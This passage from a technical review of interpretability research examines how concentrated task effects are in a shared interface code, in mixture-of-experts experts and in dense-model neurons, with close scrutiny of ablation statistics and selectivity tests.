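The paper also doesn't state a unit for the effects. They can't be values of the divergence used to score distortion, which never exceeds 0.693 nats (1 bit). They could be changes in logits or an unbounded divergence. The value 1.981 is also the paper's description length for the Distributed interface in Qwen, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

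### What does the average cover?

Ma and colleagues don't say whether 1.981 is the average for all 64 dimensions or only for the seven that passed.

If it covers all 64 dimensions, the effects add up to 126.8. No dimension's effect exceeds 2.904, so the seven largest add up to at most 20.3, or 16% of the total. The participation ratio must be at least 43.7, which is the total divided by the largest effect. A readout pointing in a random direction would give about 41. On this reading, the effect is spread at least as evenly as expected from a code with no special axes. At least 42 of the 64 dimensions would also have to exceed 0.217, the largest effect of any random direction, so it would be surprising that only seven passed.

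If the average covers only the seven dimensions, their effects add up to 13.9 and the effects of the other 57 are unknown. The seven would account for about 75% of the total effect if the others were as weak as the average random direction, but only 33% if the others averaged 0.5. Noise could keep dimensions with effects of 0.5 from passing, as in the earlier example of two codes.

The reported average could cover all 64 dimensions or only seven. The table places it beside an average over random directions, which suggests all 64, but the paper also describes the effects as sparse, which fits seven better. The 95% confidence interval, 1.742 to 2.231, doesn't show which is right, because its width depends on whether the researchers resampled dimensions, training runs or task families.

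### Is a ratio of 23.9 large?

A random direction in a wide network barely overlaps with any particular small subspace. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) includes a proof that projecting onto a random subspace of *k* out of *d* dimensions keeps, on average, a fraction *k*/*d* of a squared quantity. By the same geometry, a random direction in Qwen's 1,536-dimensional hidden state has, on average, 64/1,536, or 1/24, of its squared length inside the code's 64 dimensions.

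Suppose that later layers respond only to those 64 dimensions, which correspond to perpendicular directions, and that every disturbance has the same length. If effects grow with the square of the disturbance, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence does for small changes, the average dimension of the code has exactly 24 times the effect of the average random direction, whether one dimension has all the effect or all 64 share it equally. The table gives the expected ratios for other cases.

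| Source of the random directions | Effect proportional to the disturbance | Effect proportional to its square |
|---|---|---|
| The 64-dimensional code | at most 1.3 | 1 |
| Qwen's hidden state | at most 6.1 | 24 |
| Llama's hidden state | at most 10 | 64 |

The reported 23.9 is very close to 24, but this could be chance. Ma and colleagues don't say which model, score or source of random directions they used, and the square rule becomes inaccurate for large changes. If the effects are proportional to the disturbance rather than its square, 23.9 is too high for an average over all 64 dimensions. In that case, either the average covers only the strongest dimensions, or the code's dimensions received larger disturbances than the random directions.

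The strongest dimension has 35 times the average random effect. This is also unremarkable, since the best direction for a linear readout of Qwen's hidden state would have 49 times the average.

A fairer control would use directions that more closely resemble the code. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a steering vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The vector is the average difference between the hidden states for contrasting pairs of examples. They compared it with three sets of 320 directions, adjusting the strength of each direction so that all disturbed responses to unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The steering vector had an effect of 4.23.

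| Comparison directions | Effect at the 95th percentile | Number that beat the steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions of activity | 3.84 | 0 |
| Same pairs, with the sign of each difference chosen at random | 4.12 | 4 |

The random directions were a weak comparison because they were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. The random-sign directions were often too similar to it. A quarter of them had a cosine similarity with it above 0.5, and all four that beat it were above 0.8, so those four were largely versions of the same direction. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how closely the comparison directions align with the tested direction.

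### Why dimension 42 has no fixed meaning

The number 42 is only a position in the encoder's output list. Another training run could put the same information in position 7 or spread it over all 64 positions.

Suppose a code has four dimensions, and a later computation depends only on the first, with a weight of 2. Steps of length one along the four dimensions then have effects of 2, 0, 0 and 0. If we rotate the code so that the old first dimension is an equal mixture of all four new ones, and adjust the reconstructor to undo the rotation, the language model, the reconstructed hidden states and the model's answers all stay the same. But the four effects are now 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the participation ratio has risen from 1 to 4.

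Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, prove that rotating the code of a linear autoencoder leaves its reconstructions unchanged. They also found a case where good reconstruction didn't keep information concentrated in a few features. They repeatedly trained Pythia-160M on its own output, then adapted a sparse autoencoder to the changed model. This largely restored reconstruction quality, and classifiers that used all the autoencoder's features recovered too, so the information was still there. But classifiers that used only the best one, two or five features still did worse than in a control model trained on real text.

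Sparse autoencoders are partly protected against arbitrary rotation because their training favours codes with few active features, but their features still often change between runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that autoencoders for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in their random initialization.

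Subspaces can be more stable across training runs than the features that span them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features had a close match in nearly every other run, while about 10% had a close match in almost no other run. Yet the features that rarely recurred spanned similar subspaces from run to run. In a simulation with known features, those that lay in the same plane were hard to recover individually, because many pairs of axes describe a plane equally well.

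Ma and colleagues acknowledge that rotating their code can preserve every response and every effect of an intervention, and they don't claim that its coordinates are unique. When they replaced the words in their texts with random symbols, the resulting subspace was tilted about 15° from the English one, and 78% of transfers between the two still succeeded. This suggests that the subspace is fairly stable, but provides little evidence about its individual axes.

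The arbitrary numbering also affects the count of seven. Ma and colleagues describe it as a count across training runs, stricter than the count within a single run, but don't explain how they matched dimensions between runs. Suppose a dimension had to pass under the same number in all five runs, and each run had 41 strong dimensions out of 64, at random positions. About seven dimensions would then pass in all five runs by chance, since 64 × (41/64)⁵ = 6.9. A count of seven is therefore compatible with an effect spread over most of the code.

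### Removing larger parts of the code

Ma and colleagues also removed increasing fractions of the Shared code. Performance fell progressively, and much more than when they removed control subspaces of the same size. This supports the claim that the code matters as a whole, and the gradual decline seems to suggest that its effect is spread across its dimensions.

As with the curves from Morcos and colleagues, though, a gradual decline shows how concentrated the effect is only if the order of removal is known. If the effects simply add up, removing dimensions in random order gives a straight line on average, even when one dimension has the whole effect. Removing the strongest dimensions first would distinguish a concentrated code from a spread-out one, because the concentrated code would lose most of its effect at once. Ma and colleagues don't state the order they used.

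### Paths between layers

The researchers also test which paths through the model carry the code's effect. A path runs from an earlier layer that writes information to a later layer that uses it. They measure the effect on the model's response, block the path, and measure again. If the effect falls from 10 to 2.5, the path mediates 0.75 of it.

The 25 paths associated with the interface mediated 0.749 of the effect on average, compared with 0.150 for 25 control paths. The controls matched them in the distance between layers, the size of the disturbance and how easily interventions there change the output. This is good evidence that the model uses the interface paths, which a successful transplant alone can't show. But a path can carry all 64 numbers, so this result doesn't show how many of them matter.

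The researchers discarded about 79% of the candidate paths as too weak. The paths they kept start mostly in layers 11 to 18 and end in layers 22 to 26. The sets of paths kept in different training runs overlapped by 0.83, where 1 means identical sets.

The share of paths discarded, 79%, depends on the choice of candidate paths and the threshold. If 21 of 100 candidates were kept, adding 100 implausible ones would raise the discarded share to nearly 90% without changing the model. Raising the threshold reduced the share of paths retained from about 78% to below 10%, although the ranking of the most connected layers was stable over part of this range.

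Discarded paths can also have a large combined effect. The retained paths had an average strength of about 0.62. If 21 paths had that strength and the 79 discarded paths averaged 0.15, the discarded paths would account for 48% of the total strength. A sparse map of paths is therefore not evidence that the effect is concentrated.

### Overloading the code

Ma and colleagues also varied how many classes of state the interface had to handle at once. Its success rate was above 0.9 for one or two classes, about 0.75 for eight and about 0.5 for 32. They conclude that the code has limited capacity.

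Capacity doesn't determine how many dimensions are used, however. Five dimensions with two possible values each can distinguish 32 classes (2⁵ = 32), whereas a local code with one dimension per class needs 32 dimensions. The decline could mean that a few important dimensions became crowded, or that patterns spread over all 64 dimensions began to interfere with one another.

### The comparison with J-space

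The researchers also compared their interface with J-space, another candidate for a set of directions that many computations share. They transplanted information using each subspace and scored the results. These scores are approximate:

| Subspace | Transplantation score |
|---|---|
| J-space | 82 |
| Shared interface | 80 |
| Sparse-autoencoder or similar features | 62 |
| Directions that most affect the current output | 54 |
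| Random subspace | 41 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that J-space and their interface are equivalent in practice. The scores are close, but the paper describes the comparison as both equivalent and "non-significant". In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the difference is large enough to matter, so a non-significant result would mean that the test had failed to show equivalence.

Two subspaces with the same score can contain different directions, and the scores don't measure how the effect is divided within each subspace. The interface scored about twice as high as the random subspace. This ratio looks far smaller than the ratio of 23.9 for single dimensions, but the two tests use different scales.

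### Figures that would settle the question

The most useful addition would be a table of all 64 effects for each operation and training run, with units and standard errors. It would show whether the average of 1.981 includes all the dimensions, and whether the dimensions with strong effects influence one operation or many. Equivalent tables for Local, Mixture and Distributed would show whether Shared is unusually concentrated.

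A measure that doesn't depend on the code's axes would also help. Suppose *G* is a table of slopes, with a row for each operation's score and a column for each dimension. Its singular values s₁, s₂, … are the strengths of the independent directions through which the code affects those scores. Rotating the code doesn't change these values or their participation ratio. In the four-dimensional example, the ratio is 1 before and after the rotation. It would be 2 if a second score depended equally strongly on a perpendicular direction. Slopes describe only the effects of small disturbances, so researchers would need to check the result with ablations.

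The choice of random baseline also matters. Raw overlaps become tiny in wide networks regardless of structure, so *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compares each measured subspace with random subspaces of the same size. For the Shared code, researchers could compare the code's own dimensions with random directions inside it, using disturbances that change unrelated responses equally.

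The simplest direct test would be to remove only the seven dimensions that passed, then restore them and remove the other 57. If the seven account for 16% of the effect and the effects add up, removing them should leave about 84% of it. If they account for nearly all of it, removing the other 57 should make little difference.

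## Do mixture-of-experts models concentrate tasks in their experts?

Present evidence suggests that mixture-of-experts models usually don't concentrate tasks in their experts unless researchers train the experts for particular tasks. When researchers removed groups of experts from Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters, only one of six groups, the one that served Arabic, met a strict test of causal selectivity. Individual experts often respond to something narrow, such as an open bracket in a formula, but the model usually works without them.

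### How routing works

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every token passes through the same MLP block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller ones, the *experts*. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. The output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x is the hidden state, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, and gᵢ is its routing weight, which is zero for experts that don't run. The open model OLMoE, for example, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and runs eight of them for each token. These gates are part of the model, unlike those of the Mixture interface, which Ma and colleagues fitted to dense models from outside.

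Recording which experts the router selects for Spanish or for algebra is easy, but it measures response selectivity, which isn't enough to identify modules. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert may contribute little, because its output may be close to zero. They measure the length of the vector that the expert adds, gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, which is its routing weight times the length of its output. An expert with a weight of 0.5 and an output of length 0.1 adds 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 4 adds 0.4. A contribution that is large by this measure may still be redundant.

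### Does routing predict what happens when an expert is missing?

Engineers often shrink mixture-of-experts models by deleting the experts that seem least important. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics used for this: how often the router selects an expert, its average routing weight when selected, the average size of its activity, and how much that activity varies. They used three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), five layers in each, and 200 tokens per test. At each token, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic and measured the change in loss, then did the same for the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic predicts importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should increase the loss more.

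None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model passed the test. The reported values of Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, were all below 0.23. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.23 would mean that the highest-ranked expert mattered more than the lowest-ranked one at about 59% of tokens.

The size of an expert's activity had a positive effect in 14 of its 15 tests, with an average *d* of about 0.06. This relationship is probably real but too weak to be useful, since the highest-ranked expert would matter more at about 53% of tokens. Engmann and colleagues say that the signs of the effects are inconsistent, as one would expect from noise, which is true of average routing weight but not of activity size.

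They also ranked experts by their routing weight at the token being tested, to check that the method could detect an effect. This gave a *d* of 0.231 in the last layer of OLMoE, which they count as a success. However, they had dismissed a *d* of 0.222 in Qwen because it failed a second test that is less sensitive to extreme values. The OLMoE result fails that test too, with a *p*-value of 0.019 against a threshold of 0.01. The contrast between the four statistics and the control is therefore weaker than it looks.

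Redundancy explains much of the result. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer at one token. In the layers they tested in the first two thirds of the model, the loss rose by at most 0.083 nats on average. In the last layer, the average increase was 0.431 nats, but the median was below 0.02, and one token in 20 had an increase of more than 2.6. Most tokens hardly needed the removed experts, but a few depended on them heavily. The test removed experts from only one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that a model could lose seven eighths of its active experts in every layer at once.

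In both OLMoE and Qwen, an expert's routing weight predicted how far removing that expert would move the hidden state. But in most layers of OLMoE, a larger movement did not mean a larger change in the model's prediction. *What Gets Activated* (2026) similarly distinguishes "domain experts", defined by routing, from "driver experts", defined by their causal effect.

### What individual experts seem to do

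Herbst and colleagues make the best case that experts are meaningful units. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, from the activity of a few neurons in 12 models. A single neuron inside an expert was often enough for near-perfect recognition, whereas single neurons in dense models did much worse. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same developer that uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

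The search favoured the mixture models, though. For each concept, it took the highest-scoring expert in any layer, which gave OLMoE 1,024 candidates and the dense OLMo-7B only 32. Each expert's score also used only the tokens the router sent it. Smaller samples make scores more variable, which raises the highest score among many.

The researchers then asked another language model to describe each expert in one sentence, using the 20 passages where it contributed most. They tested each description by having a language model use it to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another continues patent and legal documents, and a third completes the rules of role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise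 in small operations rather than broad subjects such as biology.

They also grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Some gap was inevitable because merging small clusters can only hide differences, but a gap this large suggests that experts divide the vocabulary more finely than by broad subject.

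The paper's test of causal effects is less convincing. It used prompts written to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts, such as "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert should become active at "the" and promote "room". The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word, but OLMoE runs only eight experts at a time, so this shows little more than that the router selected it. On prompts written for other experts, it was inactive in 80% of cases, which is unremarkable when the average expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens. The test also adds up direct contributions without removing any experts, so it can't detect whether other components would compensate for a missing one. The paper recommends checking the descriptions with ablations.

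Removing one expert can greatly change a model's predictions on a suitable prompt. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) studied models with a purpose-built router. On the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. An effect on one prompt doesn't establish that the expert is used for medicine in general, or that removing it wouldn't affect other subjects.

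Researchers must also separate an expert's effect from that of the others in its layer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* disrupts a model's recall of a fact, then restores a whole expert layer's output to see whether the model recalls the fact again. A recovery could come from one expert or depend on the full set, so the study then restores the experts' contributions separately. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, expert 69 in layer 44 stood out repeatedly.

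### Removing families of experts from Command A+

Even if each expert does something small, a broad skill might still depend on a particular group of them. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this on Command A+, an open model from Cohere. Each expert layer has 128 experts, eight of which run for each token, plus one that runs for every token.

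The researchers recorded how the router handled different kinds of text and used this to choose six families of 16 experts, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They pre-registered the families and their expected roles before removing any experts. To remove a family, they stopped the router from selecting its experts, so other experts took their places.

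A family had to pass two tests to count as a module. First, removing it had to harm its target by more than two standard deviations above the average harm from removing random sets of 16 experts. Second, removing it had to harm every other target at most one third as much as its own, which is equivalent to requiring the earlier selectivity score, S, to be at least 0.5.

The point rule applies both tests to the measured effects. The strict rule allows for error by using the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the target and the high end for the effect elsewhere. In the table, harm is the increase in loss in nats, measured on Wikipedia articles for languages and on correct solutions for skills. The selectivity scores are calculated from the other columns.

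| Family | Harm to its target (95% interval) | Threshold from random sets | Largest harm elsewhere | S | Point rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73 to 1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.61 | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23 to 1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.50 | pass, by 0.002 | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59 to 0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.26 | fail | fail |
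| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33 to 0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.64 | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39 to 0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.48 | fail, by 0.009 | fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) | 0.19 | not reported | – | fail | fail |

Only Arabic passes the strict rule. Removing the Arabic family raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Perplexity on English text rose much less, but it still grew by about half (0.43 nats), so even this module is not cleanly separate.

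Families can fail the strict rule for different reasons. Mathematics has a slightly higher selectivity score than Arabic, but its effects are small compared with their margins of error. The Chinese family might fail because removing any 16 experts does some damage everywhere. Under the one-third rule, removing the Chinese experts can harm other languages by at most 0.21 nats, while the threshold from random sets is 0.42 nats for Chinese itself. Subtracting the harm from removing random experts first, as Li and Subramani do, would give a fairer comparison.

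The one-third rule is also more demanding than a double dissociation. Removing the Arabic family raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats and on every other language by at most 0.43, while removing the Spanish family raised the loss on Spanish by 1.29 and on Arabic by 0.43. The two languages doubly dissociate by the usual definition, but Spanish does not count as a module under the one-third rule.

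### How the verdict changes with the measurement

Salomone and colleagues scored the same removals in four ways: accuracy on test questions, loss on the text of the questions, loss on the correct solutions, and loss on ordinary text in each language. For languages, they used two collections of text. Only Arabic counted as a module in every test that could measure it.

The result for Spanish depends on the text used. The effect was clearly selective on the first collection, a set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia articles the harm to Arabic rose to almost exactly one third of the harm to Spanish. The paper's discussion attributes this to experts that the two families share. But they share only two of their 16 experts, the number expected from two random sets (16 × 16 / 128 = 2), so the overlap is a poor explanation.

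Whether the mathematics family looks selective depends on the measure. It seemed selective when measured by the loss on correct solutions. But removing it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics questions and 11 on general ones, which is far too much off-target harm to meet the one-third rule. Salomone and colleagues suggest that mathematics and general questions share reasoning machinery, which matters only when the model has to work out an answer. This is plausible, but the accuracy tests used only 25 mathematics questions and 80 general ones. The 16-point drop in mathematics amounts to four questions, so the apparent difference between the two measures could be partly chance.

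For code, accuracy on 60 programming problems didn't change, but the loss on the text of those problems rose by 1.29 nats, more than for any other skill. The loss on mathematics text rose by 0.62 nats. Measured by the loss on correct solutions, the family narrowly failed the one-third rule. The experts clearly help the model process code, but the accuracy test is too small to show whether it needs them to write code.

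The experts that the model used most widely across different kinds of text were not indispensable either. Removing up to 32 of them lowered accuracy on general questions by about 11 points, the same loss as from removing the 16 mathematics experts.

### The Qwen control and the study's limits

A test may find little modularity because it is insensitive, so Salomone and colleagues applied their analysis to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier research had found separate experts for languages and tasks. They measured the overlap between sets of frequently used experts, from 0 for sets with no experts in common to 1 for identical sets.

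| Model | Overlap between languages | Overlap between languages and tasks or skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Command A+ | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The method recovered the known structure in Qwen and found much less in Command A+. These figures describe routing, so they show that the method can find separate families, but not whether those families would pass the one-third rule after ablation. The study also had no negative control (a model known to lack modules), so it can't estimate how often the method would find a module by mistake.

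The way the researchers defined the families may have hidden some modularity. They identify experts only by number, such as experts 30 and 86, which Spanish and Arabic share, and they block them in every layer. This suggests that each family consists of the same 16 expert numbers throughout the model. But expert 30 in one layer is unrelated to expert 30 in the next, just as dimension 42 has no fixed meaning across training runs. Families chosen separately for each layer might be more selective.

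The table also compares languages only with languages and skills only with skills, so it doesn't show whether removing the Arabic family harms mathematics. Each random threshold comes from only about ten sets. Compression is a less serious concern, because an uncompressed version of the model gave almost identical results to the 4-bit version used in the main tests. Only Arabic passed the strict rule in both versions, while Spanish barely passed the point rule in the 4-bit version and barely failed it in the uncompressed one.

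The results are compatible with experts specialising in small operations. Mathematics, code and general reasoning probably all need experts that close brackets or continue lists, so removing the experts that one skill uses most will harm the others. Arabic has its own script and vocabulary and may share fewer operations with other languages. But one successful family is too little evidence to explain why Arabic differs.

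### Are mixture models less fragile than dense ones?

In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B on 906 facts and associations, such as the capital of a country or the opposite of an adjective. They estimated each neuron's importance from how much its output raised the probability of the right answer. They then removed the most important neurons or attention heads and measured how often the right answer was still among the model's ten most likely words. The table gives the average drop in that rate.

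| Components removed | OLMoE | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most important attention head | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| Ten most important heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Most important 1% of MLP neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

The mixture model, OLMoE, was less impaired than OLMo-7B even though it lost a larger share of its heads. Ten heads are about 4% of OLMoE's 256 but only 1% of OLMo-7B's 1,024. Xu's experiments on OLMoE's attention heads showed that such losses can still impair it.

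However, importance seemed more concentrated in OLMoE. During training, its top 1% of neurons at each step received 49% of all increases in estimated importance, compared with 26% in the dense model. Redundancy could explain why OLMoE was still less vulnerable to losing its highest-scoring neurons.

Wang and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models distribute their knowledge, but the two models they compare, OLMoE and OLMo-7B, differ in more than their experts. OLMoE has half as many layers, and its developers trained it on twice as much text, with more code and mathematics. OLMo-7B is also one of the models that collapse when researchers remove two super weights. If the most important 1% of neurons included those that produce its massive activations, the 96% drop would reflect a general bottleneck rather than the way the model stores facts. Testing the damaged model on unrelated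 tasks would settle this, but removing random neurons as a comparison would not. Wang and colleagues also removed neurons and heads rather than whole experts, so their results don't show whether particular experts hold particular kinds of fact.

### Random routing and work that moves into attention

*Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) tested whether experts become useful because the router learns which tokens to send them. It used transformers small enough to train many times. Each had one attention layer followed by one feedforward block, which was either a dense MLP or a set of four experts with one active per token. The main task was to add 7 to a three-digit number, which sometimes requires carrying a 1.

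In some networks the researchers froze the router at its random starting weights. A frozen router still sends identical hidden states to the same expert, so the experts can adapt to the tokens they receive, but the router can't learn a better way to divide the tokens among them. Every version in the table got all the digits right when intact. The other columns show the percentage of digits each version got right with one part removed, averaged over five training runs.

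| Feedforward block | Without the block | Without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 11.9% | 32.3% |
| Dense, a quarter of the width | 23.7% | 19.8% |
| Four experts, learned routing | 44.3% | 16.8% |
| Four experts, random routing | 49.1% | 15.8% |

Replacing the dense block with experts made the network depend less on the block and more on attention, partly because each token can use only a quarter of the block's neurons. This limit, which the narrow dense block shares, accounts for about 12 of the 32 points between the dense network and the one with learned routing. Smithline and Mascioli attribute the rest to dividing the tokens among experts. When they let each token use two experts, accuracy without the block fell to 18.7%.

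Random routing produced about the same shift as learned routing, but the averages vary so much between runs that the data are compatible with a true difference of ten points in either direction. Learned routing clearly sped up learning on another task, addition in which the numbers wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12. Networks with learned routing mastered this task in about 10,000 passes through the data, compared with 33,000 for random routing, and one of the five random networks never mastered it.

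These networks are tiny, and on a third task, counting repeated tokens, removing the feedforward block hurt performance just as severely with experts as without. Still, the addition results suggest that ablating experts in a mixture model may miss part of a task, because training can move that part into the attention layer that all the experts share. They also show that a network can depend on its experts even when its router hasn't learned to match them to tasks.

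The same experiments tested gated units, which most current language models use in their MLP blocks and experts. An ordinary unit applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum of its inputs. A gated unit computes two weighted sums, applies the function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. On the wrap-around addition task, networks represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. Smithline and Mascioli measured how much of each neuron's response came from its strongest frequency.

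| Feedforward block | Average share from the strongest frequency |
|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary units | 0.34 |
| Dense, gated units | 0.17 |
| Experts, ordinary units | 0.48 |
| Experts, gated units | 0.16 |

All four kinds of network solved the task almost perfectly. In the gated networks, the waves were still present in a few combinations of neurons but were no longer clear in single neurons. The difference between the two dense networks is uncertain because both averages varied by more than 0.1 between runs, but the difference between the two kinds of expert is much clearer. A test of single neurons could therefore miss structure that a rotation of the axes would reveal, even inside an expert.

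### Specialisation that researchers train in

Researchers had already seen that a modular design does not guarantee a useful division of work. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small networks on artificial data generated by between 2 and 32 known rules. Each network had as many modules as there were rules, so ideally each rule would have its own module. A network could fall short of this through *collapse*, where some modules do almost nothing, or through poor *specialisation*, where several modules work on the same rule, though all of them may be active.

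One measure of collapse is 1 − R × p_min, where R is the number of modules and p_min is the share of the work that the least active module does. If four modules each do a quarter of the work, collapse is 0. If one of them does nothing, collapse is 1. Specialisation needs a separate measure, because four modules that share every rule equally show neither collapse nor specialisation. Mittal and colleagues measured specialisation by comparing the table of which module handles which rule with the closest possible one-to-one assignment.

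Networks forced to use one module per rule usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment did not arrive at one module per rule, and as the number of rules grew, they collapsed more and specialised less. Even making the choice of module depend only on the rule did not solve this. Many language models are now trained with a penalty for using experts unevenly, which counters collapse but does not by itself produce specialisation.

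AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, instead gave the experts roles in advance. They copied each layer of an existing language model four times to make experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, after four networks in the human brain. Training had three stages:

1. The experts learned from 3,055 worked examples in which another language model had assigned each sentence to one of the four.
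2. The researchers froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without any assignments.

The experts largely kept their roles through the third stage, even though it was by far the longest. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. On a broad knowledge test, different groups of subjects depended on different experts, but there was more overlap on another collection of reasoning tasks. Removing the language expert hurt performance on every benchmark, so that expert behaves more like a bottleneck than a selective module.

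The logic expert shows the selectivity that the mathematics family in Command A+ lacked under the accuracy test. The comparison isn't exact, because the logic expert is one of four large experts and the mathematics family is 16 of 128 small ones. The researchers also built their model around the distinctions they later tested, whereas Command A+ was not built around a division between mathematics and general reasoning. The result shows that a small amount of labelled training can create lasting specialisation, but it doesn't show that language models would develop this division without such training.

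Each of these experts also has its own attention layer, whereas the experts in ordinary mixture models share one. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tried a shared layer, the experts did not clearly specialise at some model sizes. This fits the finding that work can move from experts into shared attention. They have tested their method only on base models with up to three billion parameters, so it is not yet clear whether the experts would keep these roles in a model as large as Command A+.

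## What makes a dense network concentrate or spread its tasks?

Large dense language models develop groups of neurons with selective effects without anyone dividing the models into parts. Experiments on smaller networks show that training conditions affect how separate such groups become. Penalizing connections makes individual weights more selective, and controlling which data can update which weights puts a skill in a chosen part of the network, but both methods can require a lot of resources. Confining a network's activity to fewer directions does not by itself separate its tasks, and can make them interfere more.

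### Selective neurons in six large models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tested whether six dense models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, divide their work as the human brain does. Its 46 tasks belong to four domains that rely on different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

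Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the right answer, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The researchers estimated the effect of every neuron in the MLP blocks at the last token before the answer by multiplying its gradient by the difference between its activations on the two prompts. They added up each neuron's estimates over a task's prompts and selected the top 0.1%, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Two tasks from the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of the neurons selected for either task, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

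The researchers then tested the selected neurons with counterfactual ablation on all 2,070 ordered pairs of different source and target tasks from the set of 46. For each pair, they ran the model on the target task but set the source task's neurons to their activations on the altered prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't, a ratio of 10.3. In individual models, the ratio ranged from 6.1 to 12.3.

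The table breaks this down by the domain of the ablated neurons. The last column gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, when the researchers set the neurons to their average activations instead.

| Domain | Tasks | Loss in same domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio | Mean ablation in Qwen: same / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.46 | 44.3 | 6.2 / 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.01 | 10.6 | 8.0 / 0.6 |
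| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.14 | 3.9 | 1.8 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 1.99 | 4.0 | 1.9 / 0.6 |

Language has by far the highest ratio because interfering with its neurons causes almost no loss in other domains. Formal reasoning has the largest difference between the two losses, at 29 points compared with 20 for language. The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). The losses in other domains are averages, so they could hide a larger loss in one particular domain.

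Zero ablation gave a similar pattern to mean ablation, and all four domains looked selective under every method. But as with the language neurons, the other domains' losses in Qwen were much larger under counterfactual ablation. The loss for formal reasoning was 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 under mean ablation. Counterfactual values in the selected neurons can therefore cause errors across a whole domain, although the model can usually do the tasks without the information those neurons carry.

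The strongest neurons are also the most selective. When the researchers ablated the top 5% of Qwen's neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the loss within a domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the loss in other domains rose from 2.0 to 16.6. The ratio of the loss within a domain to the loss in other domains fell from 9.0 to 2.6, so many of the weaker neurons seem to serve several domains.

A written example looks cleaner than these averages. The researchers asked Qwen how heat changes a rubber band, then zeroed the top 5% of neurons for either language or physical reasoning. Without the language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. Without the physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. This double dissociation comes from a single question.

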